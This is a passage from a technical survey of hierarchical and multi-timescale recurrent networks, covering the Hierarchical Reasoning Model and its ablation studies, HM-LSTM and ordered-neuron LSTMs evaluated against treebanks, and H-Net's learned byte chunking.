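Doubling the period from one module to the next is convenient, since every update of a slow module coincides with updates of all the faster ones, but there is little evidence that it is the best spacing. Koutník and colleagues mention other series and random periods but did not test them. They also suggest setting the periods and module sizes according to the frequencies found in the data. Early experiments with a separate period for every weight went badly. If the shortest period is greater than 1, the output can't change at every step, which may help with noisy data.

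The direction of the connections depends on what the slow module is for. If connections run only from slow to fast modules, the slow module's state is easy to trace, since it depends only on its own past and the inputs it has sampled. If the slow module has to summarize what happened between its updates, it also needs connections from the fast modules. The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, for example, connects a slow and a fast module in both directions. With connections in both directions, an analyst can't treat the slow module as independent of the fast one.

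Several tests can reveal a poor choice:

| Test result | Likely problem |
|---|---|
| Removing the slowest module changes nothing | Its period is too long, or the task has nothing for it to hold |
| Delaying the whole input by one step changes the answer | Slow modules are missing inputs, and the dense version may work better |
| Errors rise when events come at unfamiliar times | The network has learned the schedule of the training data |
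| Patching shows long-term information mainly in the fast module | The slow module is too slow, or can't read what it needs |

These tests are worth repeating on a network with the same modules and connections but every period set to 1. If its modules divide the work in the same way, the different update rates do not explain the division.

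## Pairing a slow and a fast module: the Hierarchical Reasoning Model

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, built a network for solving puzzles on the same idea as the Clockwork RNN, with one module that updates often and another that updates rarely. With 27 million parameters and about 1,000 training examples per task, the network outscored much larger language models. They credited the division between the modules for this result. Other researchers have since replaced, merged and disturbed the modules to test whether the division matters, and their results conflict.

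### Two modules and an outer loop

The Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) uses recurrence to make repeated attempts at a single problem rather than to step through a sequence. For Sudoku, it receives the whole grid at once, and this input stays fixed while the network revises its answer. Each module is a small Transformer, a stack of layers in which attention updates each cell's state using information from every other cell. Each module's state holds 512 numbers per cell.

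If x is the encoded puzzle, z_L the state of the fast module and z_H the state of the slow one, the two updates are

z_L ← f_L(z_L + z_H + x)

z_H ← f_H(z_H + z_L)

The fast module updates T times while the slow state stays fixed, and then the slow module updates once. Wang and colleagues set T to 2 and ran two such cycles, giving the order fast, fast, slow, fast, fast, slow. These six updates make up one segment, after which a readout turns z_H into an answer. An outer loop runs up to 16 segments on the same puzzle, each starting from the previous segment's final states. Since each module has four layers, a puzzle can pass through 6 × 4 × 16 = 384 layers.

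The two modules have different weights and update on different schedules. Only the fast module receives the puzzle directly, and the readout uses only the slow module's state.

During training, the loss compares the answer with the correct solution after every segment, and the weights change each time, a procedure called deep supervision. To save memory, gradients flow back only through the last fast update and the last slow update of a segment, never into earlier segments. Wang and colleagues justify this one-step gradient by assuming that the states have nearly stopped changing by the end of the segment. The network also learns when to stop, so that training can move on from puzzles the network has already solved.

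### The argument for two speeds

Wang and colleagues based the design on the brain, where some regions respond quickly and others integrate information over longer periods. They also chose it because an ordinary recurrent network with a fixed input tends to settle, after which further steps change almost nothing. In HRM, the fast module starts to settle within a cycle, but the slow module's update then gives it a new state to settle toward.

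A toy version with one number per module shows the effect. Both numbers start at zero. At each fast update, the fast number moves halfway toward the slow number plus 1. At the end of each cycle, the slow number becomes half the fast one. Over two cycles of two fast updates each, the fast number changes by 0.50, 0.25, 0.31 and 0.16. If the slow number never changed, the changes would be 0.50, 0.25, 0.13 and 0.06. Wang and colleagues measured the same pattern in HRM, where the fast state's changes shrank within each cycle and jumped after each slow update.

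HRM scored 40.3% on ARC-AGI-1, a set of puzzles in which the solver infers a rule from a few pairs of colored grids and applies it to a new grid. OpenAI's o3-mini-high, a strong language model at the time, scored 34.5%. HRM also solved 55% of the hard Sudokus in the Sudoku-Extreme collection and about 75% of a set of 30-by-30 mazes, while the language models in the comparison solved none of either.

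These scores show that the whole system works, but not which part is responsible. In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) points out that the HRM paper has no table of results with individual parts removed.

### Replacing the pair with a single module

ARC Prize, the organization that runs the ARC-AGI benchmark, published the first such tests in August 2025. It confirmed that HRM performs well for its size, scoring 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, though only 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2. In *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*, it then replaced the two modules with an ordinary Transformer of the same size and kept the rest of the system unchanged. The Transformer scored within about 5 percentage points of HRM without any tuning of its own. The two scored the same with a single segment. HRM scored higher with more segments, but it also did more computation per segment.

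The outer loop had a much larger effect. Going from one segment to two raised the score by 13 points, and going from one to eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training. A network trained with up to 16 segments but tested with one scored over 15 points higher than a network trained and tested with one.

*Hierarchical Reasoning Models* (Ge, Liao and Poggio, 2025) tests a version without the slow module, in which the fast module is doubled to eight layers so that the total stays the same. Its training curves were similar to the original's or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. A shorter training time is expected because the single module runs once per segment, so a puzzle passes through 8 layers per segment instead of 24.

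In both tests, the replacement was still recurrent, because it carried its state from one segment to the next. Recurrence is clearly necessary for Sudoku. In *Dissecting Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Rodrigues and Kang (2026) trained four alternatives to HRM on Sudoku-Extreme. A Transformer that made a single pass solved at most 0.4% of the test puzzles. A Transformer of the same size that updated one state 16 times solved 51.4%, slightly more than HRM on the same puzzles.

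Rodrigues and Kang got that figure by saving several versions of the network and choosing the one that scored best on the test puzzles. After two more passes through the training data, the same network solved only 25.4%. A single-state network can therefore match HRM, but its accuracy can halve if training runs slightly too long.

### One network with two states

Jolicoeur-Martineau simplified HRM in a different way. The Tiny Recursive Model (TRM) keeps both states but updates them with the same two-layer network. Only the inputs indicate which state is being updated, since they include the puzzle for the fast state but not for the slow one. Each state has its own schedule and inputs, so TRM still has two modules in the sense used here, although they share weights.

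Jolicoeur-Martineau also drops the brain analogy and interprets the slow state as the current answer and the fast state as the working behind it. Decoding TRM's slow state gives a recognizable Sudoku solution, while decoding its fast state doesn't. A network with only one state would have to store the answer and the working together.

With at most 7 million parameters, TRM solved 87.4% of Sudoku-Extreme and 85% of the mazes, and scored 45% on ARC-AGI-1. Using separate networks for the two states doubled the number of parameters but lowered the Sudoku score to 82.4%. TRM trains through a whole cycle of updates, and using HRM's one-step gradient instead lowered the Sudoku score to 56.5%, almost the same as HRM's. Much of HRM's weakness on Sudoku therefore seems to come from the one-step gradient.

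However, merging the two states into one lowered TRM's score to 71.9%. This seems to contradict the finding, by both Ge and colleagues and Rodrigues and Kang, that HRM needed only one state. The conflict can't be due to a difference in tasks, since Rodrigues and Kang used the same Sudoku collection.

Glass, Zhang and Swoboda (2026) give the best explanation so far in *Simpler Tiny Recursive Models*. Their network, STRM, has one state and one update rule. It uses the update for slow units from the previous section, but each of the 512 units in a cell has its own fixed rate α, from 1 (an ordinary unit) down to 1/49 (the slowest). The readout receives only the slower half of the units, much as HRM's readout receives only the slow state. The table compares the designs on Sudoku-Extreme.

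| Network | States | Separate weight sets | Puzzles solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| HRM | 2 | 2 | 55.0% |
| TRM with separate networks | 2 | 2 | 82.4% |
| TRM | 2 | 1 | 87.4% |
| TRM with one state | 1 | 1 | 71.9% |
| STRM, every rate set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 55.0% |
| STRM, every rate set to 1/7 | 1 | 1 | 81.9% |
| STRM, readout from all units | 1 | 1 | 86.9% |
| STRM | 1 | 1 | 91.2% |

With every rate set to 1, the network solved 99.3% of its training puzzles but only 55.0% of new ones, so it had largely memorized the training set. Slowing all the units by the same amount recovered most of the lost accuracy, and giving them different rates added another 9 points. Glass and colleagues argue that TRM's slow state likewise prevents memorization, because results from the fast state reach the answer only after a delay and through a narrow route.

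This would explain why the earlier tests disagreed. A second state helps if nothing else prevents memorization, but HRM's training shortcut limited its accuracy, so a single state could match it. The explanation is plausible but not fully tested, because Glass and colleagues did not retrain HRM or the single-state networks from the earlier studies.

The results also depend on when training stops. In Glass and colleagues' own runs, TRM reached 88.3% at its best but ended at 77.3%, while STRM reached 92.1% and ended at 91.2%. STRM's lead was therefore about 4 points when each model was at its best and about 14 at the end of training. On mazes, their best results were about equal, at 94.2% for STRM and 94.5% for TRM.

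So different update rates seem to help on puzzles, but they don't require separate modules. For an analyst, STRM's disadvantage is that every unit can affect every other at each update. The designer has imposed only one boundary, between the slower half of the units, which reaches the readout, and the faster half, which doesn't.

### The opposite result in language modeling

The strongest evidence for the hierarchy comes from language modeling. *Hierarchical vs. Flat Iteration in Shared-Weight Transformers* (Han, 2026) adapted HRM to predict the next word and compared it with a flat network that applies one Transformer block 12 times. Both had about 1.2 billion parameters. The two-speed network reached a loss of 4.18 nats (a perplexity of about 65), while the flat one stalled near 7.6 nats (about 2,000). Changing the flat network's learning rate and starting weights did not help.

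A gap this large suggests that something is wrong with the flat network, and there are several signs that its problem is not the lack of a slow module. A smaller flat network, with 474 million parameters, did better than the large one, at 6.40 nats. A wider network of the same kind should be able to represent nearly anything the narrower one can, so the large network probably failed to train properly. Guessing uniformly among all possible words gives a loss of 10.8, but the largest flat network started at 139. (A poor start isn't the whole explanation, because one flat run that started normally stalled at the same level.)

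The two-speed network also has other advantages. Han describes added gates that limit how much each update can change the state. The network's output combines the slow state, the fast state and the encoded input, which has passed through its own Transformer block. Even if the recurrence did nothing useful, the network could still work as a one-layer Transformer. An ordinary two-layer Transformer reached 4.51 nats in Han's experiments, so this shortcut alone might account for much of the gap.

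Han's own results also cast doubt on the importance of different speeds. When the slow module updated after every fast update instead of every third one, the loss fell from 4.20 to 4.08. The comparison is confounded, because this version also made fewer updates in total and backpropagated through a larger share of them. Still, the network did better without the difference in speed, so that difference is unlikely to explain a gap of 3.4 nats.

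The difference in task may also matter. The puzzle networks were trained repeatedly on variations of the same 1,000 puzzles, so their main problem was memorization. Han's networks were trained fairly briefly on a large collection of web text, where the main problem was learning quickly and stably. A slow module could help with either problem, but for different reasons. Testing whether it helps with text would require giving Han's flat network the same gates and the same route from input to output as the network with the slow module.

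### What each module does

Even if the hierarchy doesn't improve accuracy, it may make the network easier to analyze. Rodrigues and Kang tested this on the published versions of HRM. They set one of the two states to zero or replaced it with the corresponding state from a different puzzle. The table shows the change, in percentage points, in the share of correct cells for Sudoku and the share of answers with a valid path for mazes.

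| Intervention | Sudoku, slow state | Sudoku, fast state | Mazes, slow state | Mazes, fast state |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero in every segment | −19.3 | −19.3 | −32.5 | −8.5 |
| Zero in the last segment only | −26.0 | −1.0 at most | −38.5 | −4.5 at most |
| Patch in the fifth segment | −60.6 | −2.3 | −0.8 | −43.2 |

In Sudoku, patching in a slow state from another puzzle pushed the answer toward that puzzle's solution, even overwriting some of the digits given in the grid, while patching in a fast state from another puzzle made almost no difference. The slow state therefore carries the solution from segment to segment.

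Zeroing either state in every segment lowered the Sudoku score by the same 19.3 points, so HRM needs its fast state for this task. It can apparently rebuild that state after losing it once. Zeroing the slow state only in the last segment lowered the score more than zeroing it in every segment, so the size of the drop doesn't reliably measure how much information a state holds.

In mazes, the fast state carries the path while the network is computing it. Patching the slow state, which means replacing it with one from another maze, had little effect until the last segment, when it lowered the score by 26 points. Yet zeroing the slow state hurt performance more than zeroing the fast one, probably because the network can recompute a missing fast state from the maze and the slow state, whereas a fast state from another maze gives it the wrong information. Using zeroing alone would have led to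 the wrong conclusion about which state holds the path.

The wiring explains part of this pattern, since only the slow state reaches the readout and late changes to it are bound to affect the answer. The fast state's role in mazes is more informative because the wiring doesn't guarantee it. That role may reflect how early HRM finishes this task. The share of valid paths rose from 25% after the first segment to 89% after the second, then leveled off near 93%, so there was little left for the slow state to refine.

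Rodrigues and Kang also trained probes to read facts about the puzzle from each state. For example, a probe told whether a digit broke the rule for its row with 88.3% accuracy from the slow state and 88.2% from the fast one. Probing showed no division of labor in Sudoku, although patching had shown a sharp one.

A probe reads a variable along one direction w in the state. To test whether the network uses that direction, Rodrigues and Kang removed it with

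z ← z − (z · w) w

where w has length 1. The removal had little effect, no more than removing a random direction. The network may store the same information in several directions, or the probe may have found a by-product of the computation. Either way, information that a probe can read is not necessarily information that the network depends on.

They then tried sparse autoencoders, which re-express a state as a small number of active features out of a thousand or more. Removing the 50 most active features lowered Sudoku cell accuracy by 3.6 points, compared with 3.4 points for 50 random ones. The division between the modules helps locate the solution, but these methods did not break either module down further.

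In language modeling, Han found that freezing the slow module at its starting state raised the loss from 4.3 to 8.3 nats in the network with 12 fast updates and from 4.4 to 5.3 in the one with four. Han interprets this as evidence that the hierarchy is essential. But the frozen state had a vector length of 56.6, whereas the slow state's length normally stayed between 7 and 10 after the first slow update. From then on, the fast module received a signal at least five times as large as usual, which could ruin its output even if the slow state held little information. Freezing the slow module at a typical state from other text would be a fairer test.

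### Planning, refining and guessing

Wang and colleagues describe the slow module as a planner and the fast one as a worker that fills in the details. If so, a disturbance to the slow state should spread widely across the puzzle, while a disturbance to the fast state should stay close to where it started. In *Interaction Locality in Hierarchical Recursive Reasoning*, Miyanishi and Morimura (2026) tested this in HRM and TRM by adding noise to a state at one position and measuring what fraction of the resulting change stayed nearby, such as in adjacent cells of a maze path or in the same 3-by-3 box of a Sudoku.

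They found the opposite. On all three tasks and in both models, disturbances within the slow state stayed at least as close to their source as those within the fast state. The difference was largest for TRM on mazes, where 58% of the change in the slow state stayed nearby, compared with 3.2% in the fast state and 2.6% expected by chance. By the next cycle, only 3.9% of the slow state's change was still nearby. The slow state thus seems to hold local results, which later updates spread across the grid. This fits Jolicoeur-Martineau's view of the slow state as the current answer better than the idea that it is an abstract plan.

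Ren and Liu (2026), in *Are Your Reasoning Models Reasoning or Guessing?*, question whether HRM refines its answers gradually. They treated the two modules as one unit and followed individual Sudokus from segment to segment. On a typical hard puzzle, the error stayed flat for many segments and then dropped to zero almost at once. In other cases, the network got stuck on a wrong answer. The gradual improvement that Rodrigues and Kang measured is compatible with this, because sudden improvements at different times look gradual when averaged over many puzzles.

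HRM also failed on puzzles that a careful planner would solve. It sometimes got a Sudoku wrong when only one cell was blank, and on very easy puzzles it kept a correct answer only about 75% of the time. Losing a correct answer contradicts the assumption behind the one-step gradient that the states stop changing once the network finds the solution. Adding easier versions of the training puzzles fixed these failures and raised accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme from 55.0% to 59.9%. Ren and Liu then raised accuracy to 96.9%, still without changing either module, by combining the answers from altered inputs and several saved versions of the network.

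### Control models to train first

Before crediting the hierarchy, a designer can train simpler networks that each remove one possible explanation:

| Control model | If it does as well as the pair |
|---|---|
| One module with the same number of weights and the same outer loop | The pair is unnecessary |
| One module that applies as many layers per answer | Any gain over a cheaper single module came from more computation |
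| Two states updated by one network | The modules don't need their own weights |
| Two modules that update equally often | The difference in speed is unnecessary |
| One state with a range of update rates and a readout from the slow units | Slow averaging is enough without separate modules |

All of these should have the same gates and the same routes from input to output as the original. Each also needs its own tuning. Han's two-speed network did worse than an ordinary four-layer Transformer under fixed settings (4.90 nats against 4.70), but better after a search over eight settings for each (4.31 against 4.54). The designer should also use puzzles outside the final test to decide when to stop training, because single-state networks and TRM can lose a lot of accuracy late in training.

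The amount of training data can matter as much as the design. Glass and colleagues trained a successor to TRM called the Recursive Stem Model on 1,000 Sudokus, and it never solved more than about 20% of the test puzzles. Its developer had reported 97.5% after training on 3.8 million puzzles and allowing extra computation at test time. A slow module that helps only when the training set is small is probably preventing memorization, which more data might also prevent.

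Even if a simpler network matches the pair, the pair may still be worth keeping. Rodrigues and Kang suggest that the hierarchy's real value is that it gives the analyst two states to disturb separately. But the slow state held the solution in Sudoku and the fast state held the path in mazes, so the analyst can't infer a state's role from its module's name and has to repeat the patching for every task.

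## Building a hierarchy for language and comparing it with grammar

Fixed update periods suit language poorly because words and phrases vary in length. Some recurrent language models therefore have levels whose updates depend on the text. One model learns when to update its higher layers, and another learns how many of its ranked units to erase at each word.

Language also lets an analyst check a network's levels against units that people defined independently of the network, which most tasks don't allow. Linguists have already divided many sentences into phrases, words and morphemes (the smallest meaningful parts of words, such as "walk" and "ing" in "walking").

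### Learning where segments end

Chung, Ahn and Bengio (2016), in *Hierarchical Multiscale Recurrent Neural Networks*, stacked three LSTM layers that read text one character at a time. Each of the lower two layers has a boundary detector, which outputs 1 to mark the end of a segment and 0 otherwise. The boundaries determine which of three operations a layer applies to its memory cell c:

- Flush, if the layer itself marked a boundary at the previous step: c_t = i_t * g_t
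- Update, if it did not, but the layer below marks a boundary now: c_t = f_t * c_(t-1) + i_t * g_t
- Copy, in all other cases: c_t = c_(t-1)

Here g_t is the candidate content, and f_t and i_t are the gates for keeping old content and writing new content. The first layer never copies, because every character counts as a boundary below it. If that layer marks a boundary at each space, the text "an ox" produces these operations:

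| Character | Layer 1 | Boundary in layer 1 | Layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| a | Update | No | Copy |
| n | Update | No | Copy |
| space | Update | Yes | Update |
| o | Flush | No | Copy |
| x | Update | No | Copy |

At the space, layer 2 receives layer 1's information about "an". At the next character, layer 1 resets its memory cell and takes layer 2's state as an extra input. Layer 2's state therefore does not change within a word, so an analyst can alter it for a whole word with one patch.

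*Revisiting the Hierarchical Multiscale LSTM* (Kádár, Chrupała and colleagues, 2018) points out that some information about the old segment still passes into the new one after a flush, because the gates and the candidate content depend on the layer's previous output state.

On one 270-character passage, the first layer of the hierarchical multiscale LSTM (HM-LSTM) updated 270 times, the second 56 times and the third 9 times, for a total of 335 updates, compared with 810 for an ordinary three-layer network. The HM-LSTM scored 1.24 bits per character on the Penn Treebank, compared with 1.29 for an LSTM and 1.40 for a Clockwork RNN. In passages that Chung and colleagues show, the first layer's boundaries mostly fall at spaces, but some fall inside words, as between "tele" and "phone". One second-layer segment ends after "move their telephones a" and the next begins with "little closer", which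 splits the phrase "a little closer".

These passages are the only evidence that the layers found linguistic units, and Kádár and colleagues could not reproduce them. They used the original code, added features the paper describes but the code lacked, and varied one part of the design at a time. During training, the gradient of a line replaces the gradient of the boundary detector's yes-or-no output. The slope in the table is the steepness of that line.

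| Network | Bits per character | Characters marked by layer 1 | Characters marked by layer 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| HM-LSTM, slope 0.5 | 1.27 | 42% | 9% |
| HM-LSTM, slope 0.25 | 1.27 | 31% | 21% |
| HM-LSTM, simpler output layer | 1.25 | 64% | 31% |
| HM-LSTM with plain recurrent units | 1.40 | 0% | 100% |
| LSTM | 1.32 | – | – |
| LSTM, simpler output layer | 1.26 | – | – |

English text has a space roughly every six characters, so a layer that marks 42% or 64% of characters as boundaries cannot be marking only the ends of words. Changing the slope more than doubled the second layer's boundary rate without affecting the score. Once both networks had the simpler output layer, the hierarchy's advantage over the LSTM was only 0.01 bits.

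Kádár and colleagues showed that the same design can predict equally well with very different boundaries. But their study doesn't prove that the original network failed to find words, because they lacked some details of the first experiments, including how the text was prepared, and they judged the boundaries from examples and overall rates instead of scoring them against real word boundaries.

### Ranking the units

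*Ordered Neurons* (Shen, Tan and colleagues, 2018) puts the levels of the hierarchy inside a single LSTM layer by ranking its units. High-ranking units are meant to hold information that lasts for a whole clause or sentence, and low-ranking units are meant to hold information about the current phrase. Erasing a unit also erases every unit ranked below it.

Take four units, from lowest to highest rank. From the current word and the previous state, the network computes four probabilities that add up to 1, say (0.1, 0.6, 0.2, 0.1). Each is the probability that the unit in that position is the lowest one to survive. A unit survives if it or any unit below it is the lowest survivor, so its chance of surviving is the running total:

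(0.1, 0.1 + 0.6, 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2, 0.1 + 0.6 + 0.2 + 0.1) = (0.1, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0)

This operation is the cumulative softmax, and its result is a master forget gate m_f. The lowest unit keeps a tenth of its content and the highest keeps all of it. Because a running total never falls, this gate never erases a larger share of a unit than of the units below it.

A second master gate, m_i, controls writing. It is 1 minus another cumulative softmax, so it is largest for the lowest units. The master gates combine with the LSTM's ordinary gates f and i as follows:

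c_t = m_f * (f * m_i + 1 − m_i) * c_(t-1) + m_i * (i * m_f + 1 − m_f) * g_t

If m_f is 0 and m_i is 1, new content replaces the old. If m_f is 1 and m_i is 0, the old content stays unchanged. If both are 1, the equation reduces to the ordinary LSTM update, in which each unit has its own gates. A lower unit can then keep its content while a higher one loses it, so the ranking is not absolute.

Groups of ten units share a rank, so a layer of 1,150 units has 115 ranks. Every gate depends on the whole previous state, so these groups are not independent modules in either the structural or the dynamical sense. The designer fixes the order of the units, but the boundary between long-term and short-term memory changes with every word.

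### Reading and scoring a tree

The phrases in a sentence nest inside each other and form a tree. In "the dog chased a cat", the phrase "a cat" is part of "chased a cat". A treebank is a collection of sentences whose trees linguists have marked by hand. To compare the ordered-neurons LSTM (ON-LSTM) with a treebank, Shen and colleagues assumed that the model should erase more units at the end of a large phrase than at the end of a small one. They measured the expected number of erased units at each word. For the gate above, this is 0.9 + 0.3 + 0.1 + 0 = 1.3.

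A procedure turns these numbers into a tree. It splits the sentence before the word with the largest number, separates that word from everything after it, and repeats both steps on each remaining part. If the numbers for "the dog chased a cat" are 1, 0, 5, 3 and 1, the first split comes before "chased", and the result is ((the dog) (chased (a cat))).

The usual score is unlabeled F1, which compares the words each phrase contains and ignores phrase names such as "noun phrase". Precision P is the share of the network's phrases that are in the treebank's tree, recall R is the share of the treebank's phrases that the network found, and F1 = 2PR / (P + R). *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* (2019) ignores punctuation and leaves out single words and the whole sentence, which every tree contains. It also notes that a tree made only of two-way splits cannot reach 100%, because some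 treebank phrases have three or more parts.

The example sentence has three phrases to find: "the dog", "a cat" and "chased a cat". A right-branching tree, which splits off one word at a time from the left, gives (the (dog (chased (a cat)))). It contains two of the three phrases and scores 67%, although building it requires no knowledge of the sentence. The mirror-image left-branching tree scores 33%. English phrases tend to branch to the right, so any method that favors right-branching trees does well.

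Shen and colleagues trained a three-layer ON-LSTM five times and compared it with such controls. The table gives the average F1, in percent, on sentences of up to ten words and on a test set with sentences of all lengths. For the test set, it also gives the standard deviation across runs.

| Source of the tree | Short sentences | Test set |
|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, layer 1 | 35.2 | 20.0 ± 2.8 |
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | 65.1 | 47.7 ± 1.5 |
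| ON-LSTM, layer 3 | 54.0 | 36.6 ± 3.3 |
| Right-branching | 56.6 | 39.8 |
| Balanced | 43.4 | 24.5 |
| Random | 31.7 | 18.4 |
| Left-branching | 19.6 | 9.0 |

Only the second layer beat the right-branching control, by about 8 points on each set. The first layer scored close to random. Shen and colleagues suggest that the outer layers encode too much local detail near the input and output. That may be right, but the design doesn't indicate in advance that the second layer is the one to use, so the analyst needs some marked sentences to choose it.

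These parsing scores are now outdated, but the arguments about them still apply to any attempt to read grammar from a network's internal levels.

### How much of the tree comes from the network

The tree-reading procedure came from an earlier model, the Parsing-Reading-Predict Network (PRPN). Htut, Cho and Bowman (2018) tried to replicate its results in *Grammar Induction with Neural Language Models*. They found that the original experiments had trained the model on the test sentences, though without their trees, and had used parsing scores to decide when to stop. They then reran the experiments with separate test sentences.

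The flaws had made little difference. The version of PRPN tuned for parsing averaged 26.4% on the test set under the old procedure and 26.0% under the corrected one. A version tuned for predicting words scored 37.4%. Htut and colleagues concluded that the model was a real success, well ahead of earlier networks that learned trees indirectly, which scored between 13% and 23%.

Their right-branching control scored 16.5%, whereas Shen and colleagues report 39.8% for the same control on the same test set. Both papers give PRPN's score as 37.4%, which is 21 points above right-branching trees in one paper and 2 points below them in the other. Punctuation is a likely cause of the discrepancy. If the final period counts as a word, every phrase in a right-branching tree includes it, but most real phrases don't.

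In *A Critical Analysis of Biased Parsers in Unsupervised Parsing*, Dyer, Melis and Blunsom (2019) raised two further objections. The first is that ranking the units is unnecessary. They trained an ordinary two-layer LSTM with about as many parameters as the ON-LSTM, summed its forget gate values at each word, and gave the totals to the same procedure.

Their second objection concerns the procedure itself. After splitting a sentence before the word with the largest number, it always separates that word from the rest of its part. A right-hand part therefore can't begin with a phrase of two or more words, which rules out the correct tree for "some trees grow branches leftwards":

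((some trees) ((grow branches) leftwards))

The procedure can produce 13 of the 14 possible trees for five words, but only 2,327 of the 4,862 for ten words. It also favors right-branching trees. Given random numbers, it is twice as likely to find a phrase at the end of a sentence as one of the same length at the beginning. Dyer and colleagues compared it with a mirror-image version that favors left-branching trees.

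| Numbers given to the procedure | Version | Short sentences | Test set |
|---|---|---|---|
| ON-LSTM, layer 2 | Standard | 65.1 | 47.7 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | Standard | 60.1 | 47.0 |
| Ordinary LSTM, both layers | Mirrored | 46.3 | 33.8 |
| Random | Standard | 37.5 | 19.9 |
| Random | Mirrored | 31.6 | 16.8 |

The objection to ranking is the stronger of the two. On the test set, the networks differ by 0.7 points, less than the ON-LSTM's standard deviation across runs. The ON-LSTM leads by 5 points on short sentences, but a network with no imposed order also captures most of the phrase structure that the ON-LSTM appears to have learned.

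The bias has less effect than the mirrored scores suggest. With random numbers, the standard procedure scores only 1.6 points higher on the test set than choosing among all trees with equal probability, which scores 18.3%. The mirrored version scores 13 points lower with the LSTM's numbers, but it also splits after the chosen word instead of before it. That change would lower the score of any network that erases old content as a new phrase begins, whichever way the trees branch.

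A high score on English doesn't show whether a model has learned phrase structure or has a branching bias that happens to suit English. Dyer and colleagues suggest scoring the gaps between words, or whole spans of words, so that a parser could produce any tree, but they found no obvious quantity in an ordinary network to use as the score. Comparing different kinds of parser also helps reveal bias. *Structural Optimization Ambiguity and Simplicity Bias in Unsupervised Neural Grammar Induction* (2024) found that trees from different kinds of unsupervised parser agreed less than trees from repeated runs of one kind, which suggests that each kind has its own branching bias.

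### Grammatical behavior and given trees

Another approach is to ignore the tree and test whether the network follows grammatical rules. In a test of subject-verb agreement, a network should give a higher probability to "the dogs near the tree bark" than to "the dogs near the tree barks". Shen and colleagues trained a two-layer ON-LSTM and an LSTM of the same size on 90 million words of Wikipedia. The table gives the percentage of pairs each network got right. Random guessing would get 50% right.

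| Test | ON-LSTM | LSTM |
|---|---|---|
| Agreement in a simple sentence | 99 | 100 |
| Agreement across "near the tree" | 67 | 68 |
| Agreement across "that chased the cat" | 66 | 60 |
| Agreement across "that the cat chased" | 57 | 52 |
| "Himself" or "themselves", simple sentence | 89 | 82 |
| "Himself" or "themselves", across a clause | 57 | 58 |

The ON-LSTM did better than the LSTM when a relative clause separated subject and verb, where a lasting record of the subject should help. But both networks were near chance on the hardest of these tests, and the LSTM was slightly better on the short-range agreement tests. The results don't include the spread across training runs, so they are modest evidence for ranking one network above the other. The ON-LSTM also generalized better on an artificial logic task, where its lead over the LSTM grew as the test formulas became longer than those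 in training.

Recurrent neural network grammars, which Chris Dyer and others introduced in 2016, take their hierarchy directly from a treebank. The network generates a sentence and its tree together by opening a phrase, adding words or smaller phrases, and closing it. When it closes a phrase, it combines the parts into a single list of numbers that represents the whole phrase. During training, the treebank supplies the correct sequence of these actions.

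Supplying the trees did improve prediction. *Unsupervised Recurrent Neural Network Grammars* lists a perplexity of 102.4 for the original recurrent neural network grammar on the Penn Treebank, against 113.4 for a plain recurrent network. The ON-LSTM's perplexity of 56.2 isn't comparable because it comes from a different version of the data. Shen and colleagues also cite a 2018 study in which these grammars beat LSTMs at subject-verb agreement.

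The main advantage for an analyst is that each phrase has a known place in the computation, but training requires annotated parse trees. Because these trees were part of the training data, their agreement with the treebank doesn't show whether a network would learn grammar from prediction alone.

### Learned boundaries in H-Net and its successors

*Dynamic Chunking for End-to-End Hierarchical Sequence Modeling* (Hwang, Wang and Gu, 2025) uses the idea behind the HM-LSTM on a much larger scale. Most language models read tokens, pieces of text from a list fixed before training. The paper's model, H-Net, reads bytes (one per English letter, three per Chinese character) and learns to group them into chunks. An encoder of four Mamba-2 layers, which are recurrent, processes every byte. A larger main network, usually a Transformer, which isn't recurrent, runs only at the start of each chunk. A recurrent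 decoder then combines the main network's latest output with the encoder's to predict the next byte.

H-Net places a boundary where neighboring bytes have dissimilar representations. The boundary score at byte t is

p_t = ½ (1 − cos(q_t, k_(t-1)))

where q_t and k_(t-1) come from the encoder's outputs at this byte and the previous one, and cos is 1 for lists that point in the same direction and −1 for opposite ones. A score of at least 0.5 starts a new chunk.

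Without further pressure, the network could mark every byte or almost none. An additional loss therefore steers it toward one boundary every N bytes:

L = N/(N − 1) × ((N − 1)FG + (1 − F)(1 − G))

F is the share of bytes marked as boundaries, and G is the average score. For N = 6, the loss is 1 when both are one sixth and 6 when both are 1, meaning every byte is marked. The designer therefore sets the approximate number of boundaries, while training determines where they go. With N = 6, the chunks averaged 4.8 bytes, close to the 4.6-byte average of a standard English tokenizer.

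Hwang and colleagues compared designs that used equal computation per byte. The table gives bits per byte (lower is better) for networks of 1.3 to 1.6 billion parameters on English. The Chinese and code networks used the same computing budget.

| Units for the main network | English | Chinese | Code |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed tokens | 0.730 | 0.740 | 0.338 |
| Chunks that end at spaces | 0.726 | 0.748 | 0.316 |
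| Learned chunks, one level | 0.728 | – | – |
| Learned chunks, two levels | 0.715 | 0.703 | 0.316 |

In English, one level of learned boundaries did no better than splitting at spaces, which is unsurprising because most of the learned boundaries fell at spaces. In Chinese, which has no spaces between words, the learned chunks had a clear advantage, though the second level may account for some of it. In smaller English networks, cutting at fixed intervals was worse than either method. Chunks of six bytes scored 0.780, against 0.755 for both spaces and learned boundaries (lower is better).

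The evidence on whether H-Net finds morphemes is contradictory. Vemula and Krishnamurthy (2026), in *What Tokens are Learned when Tokenization is Optimized Jointly with Language Modeling?*, compared its chunks with marked morphemes in 18 languages and found an F1 below 10% in every one. Models that consider every possible way of dividing a word scored from about 26% in Telugu to 65% in Hindi. Yet *H-Net++* (2025) reports 68.4% for an ordinary H-Net in Persian, one of the 18 languages, and 73.8% for its own modified version.

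Network size may explain part of the gap, since the first study's networks had about 3 million parameters and the second's had 248 million. The scoring may matter more, because a network can score well without dividing any word correctly if boundaries between words count. Recall alone is also misleading. Cutting "reaping" between all its letters finds the one true boundary, before "ing", so recall is 100%, but precision is 17% and F1 is 29%. *Confounding Factors in Relating Model Performance to Morphology* (2025) criticizes a widely used morpheme score for measuring only recall, and only at the boundary between stem and suffix.

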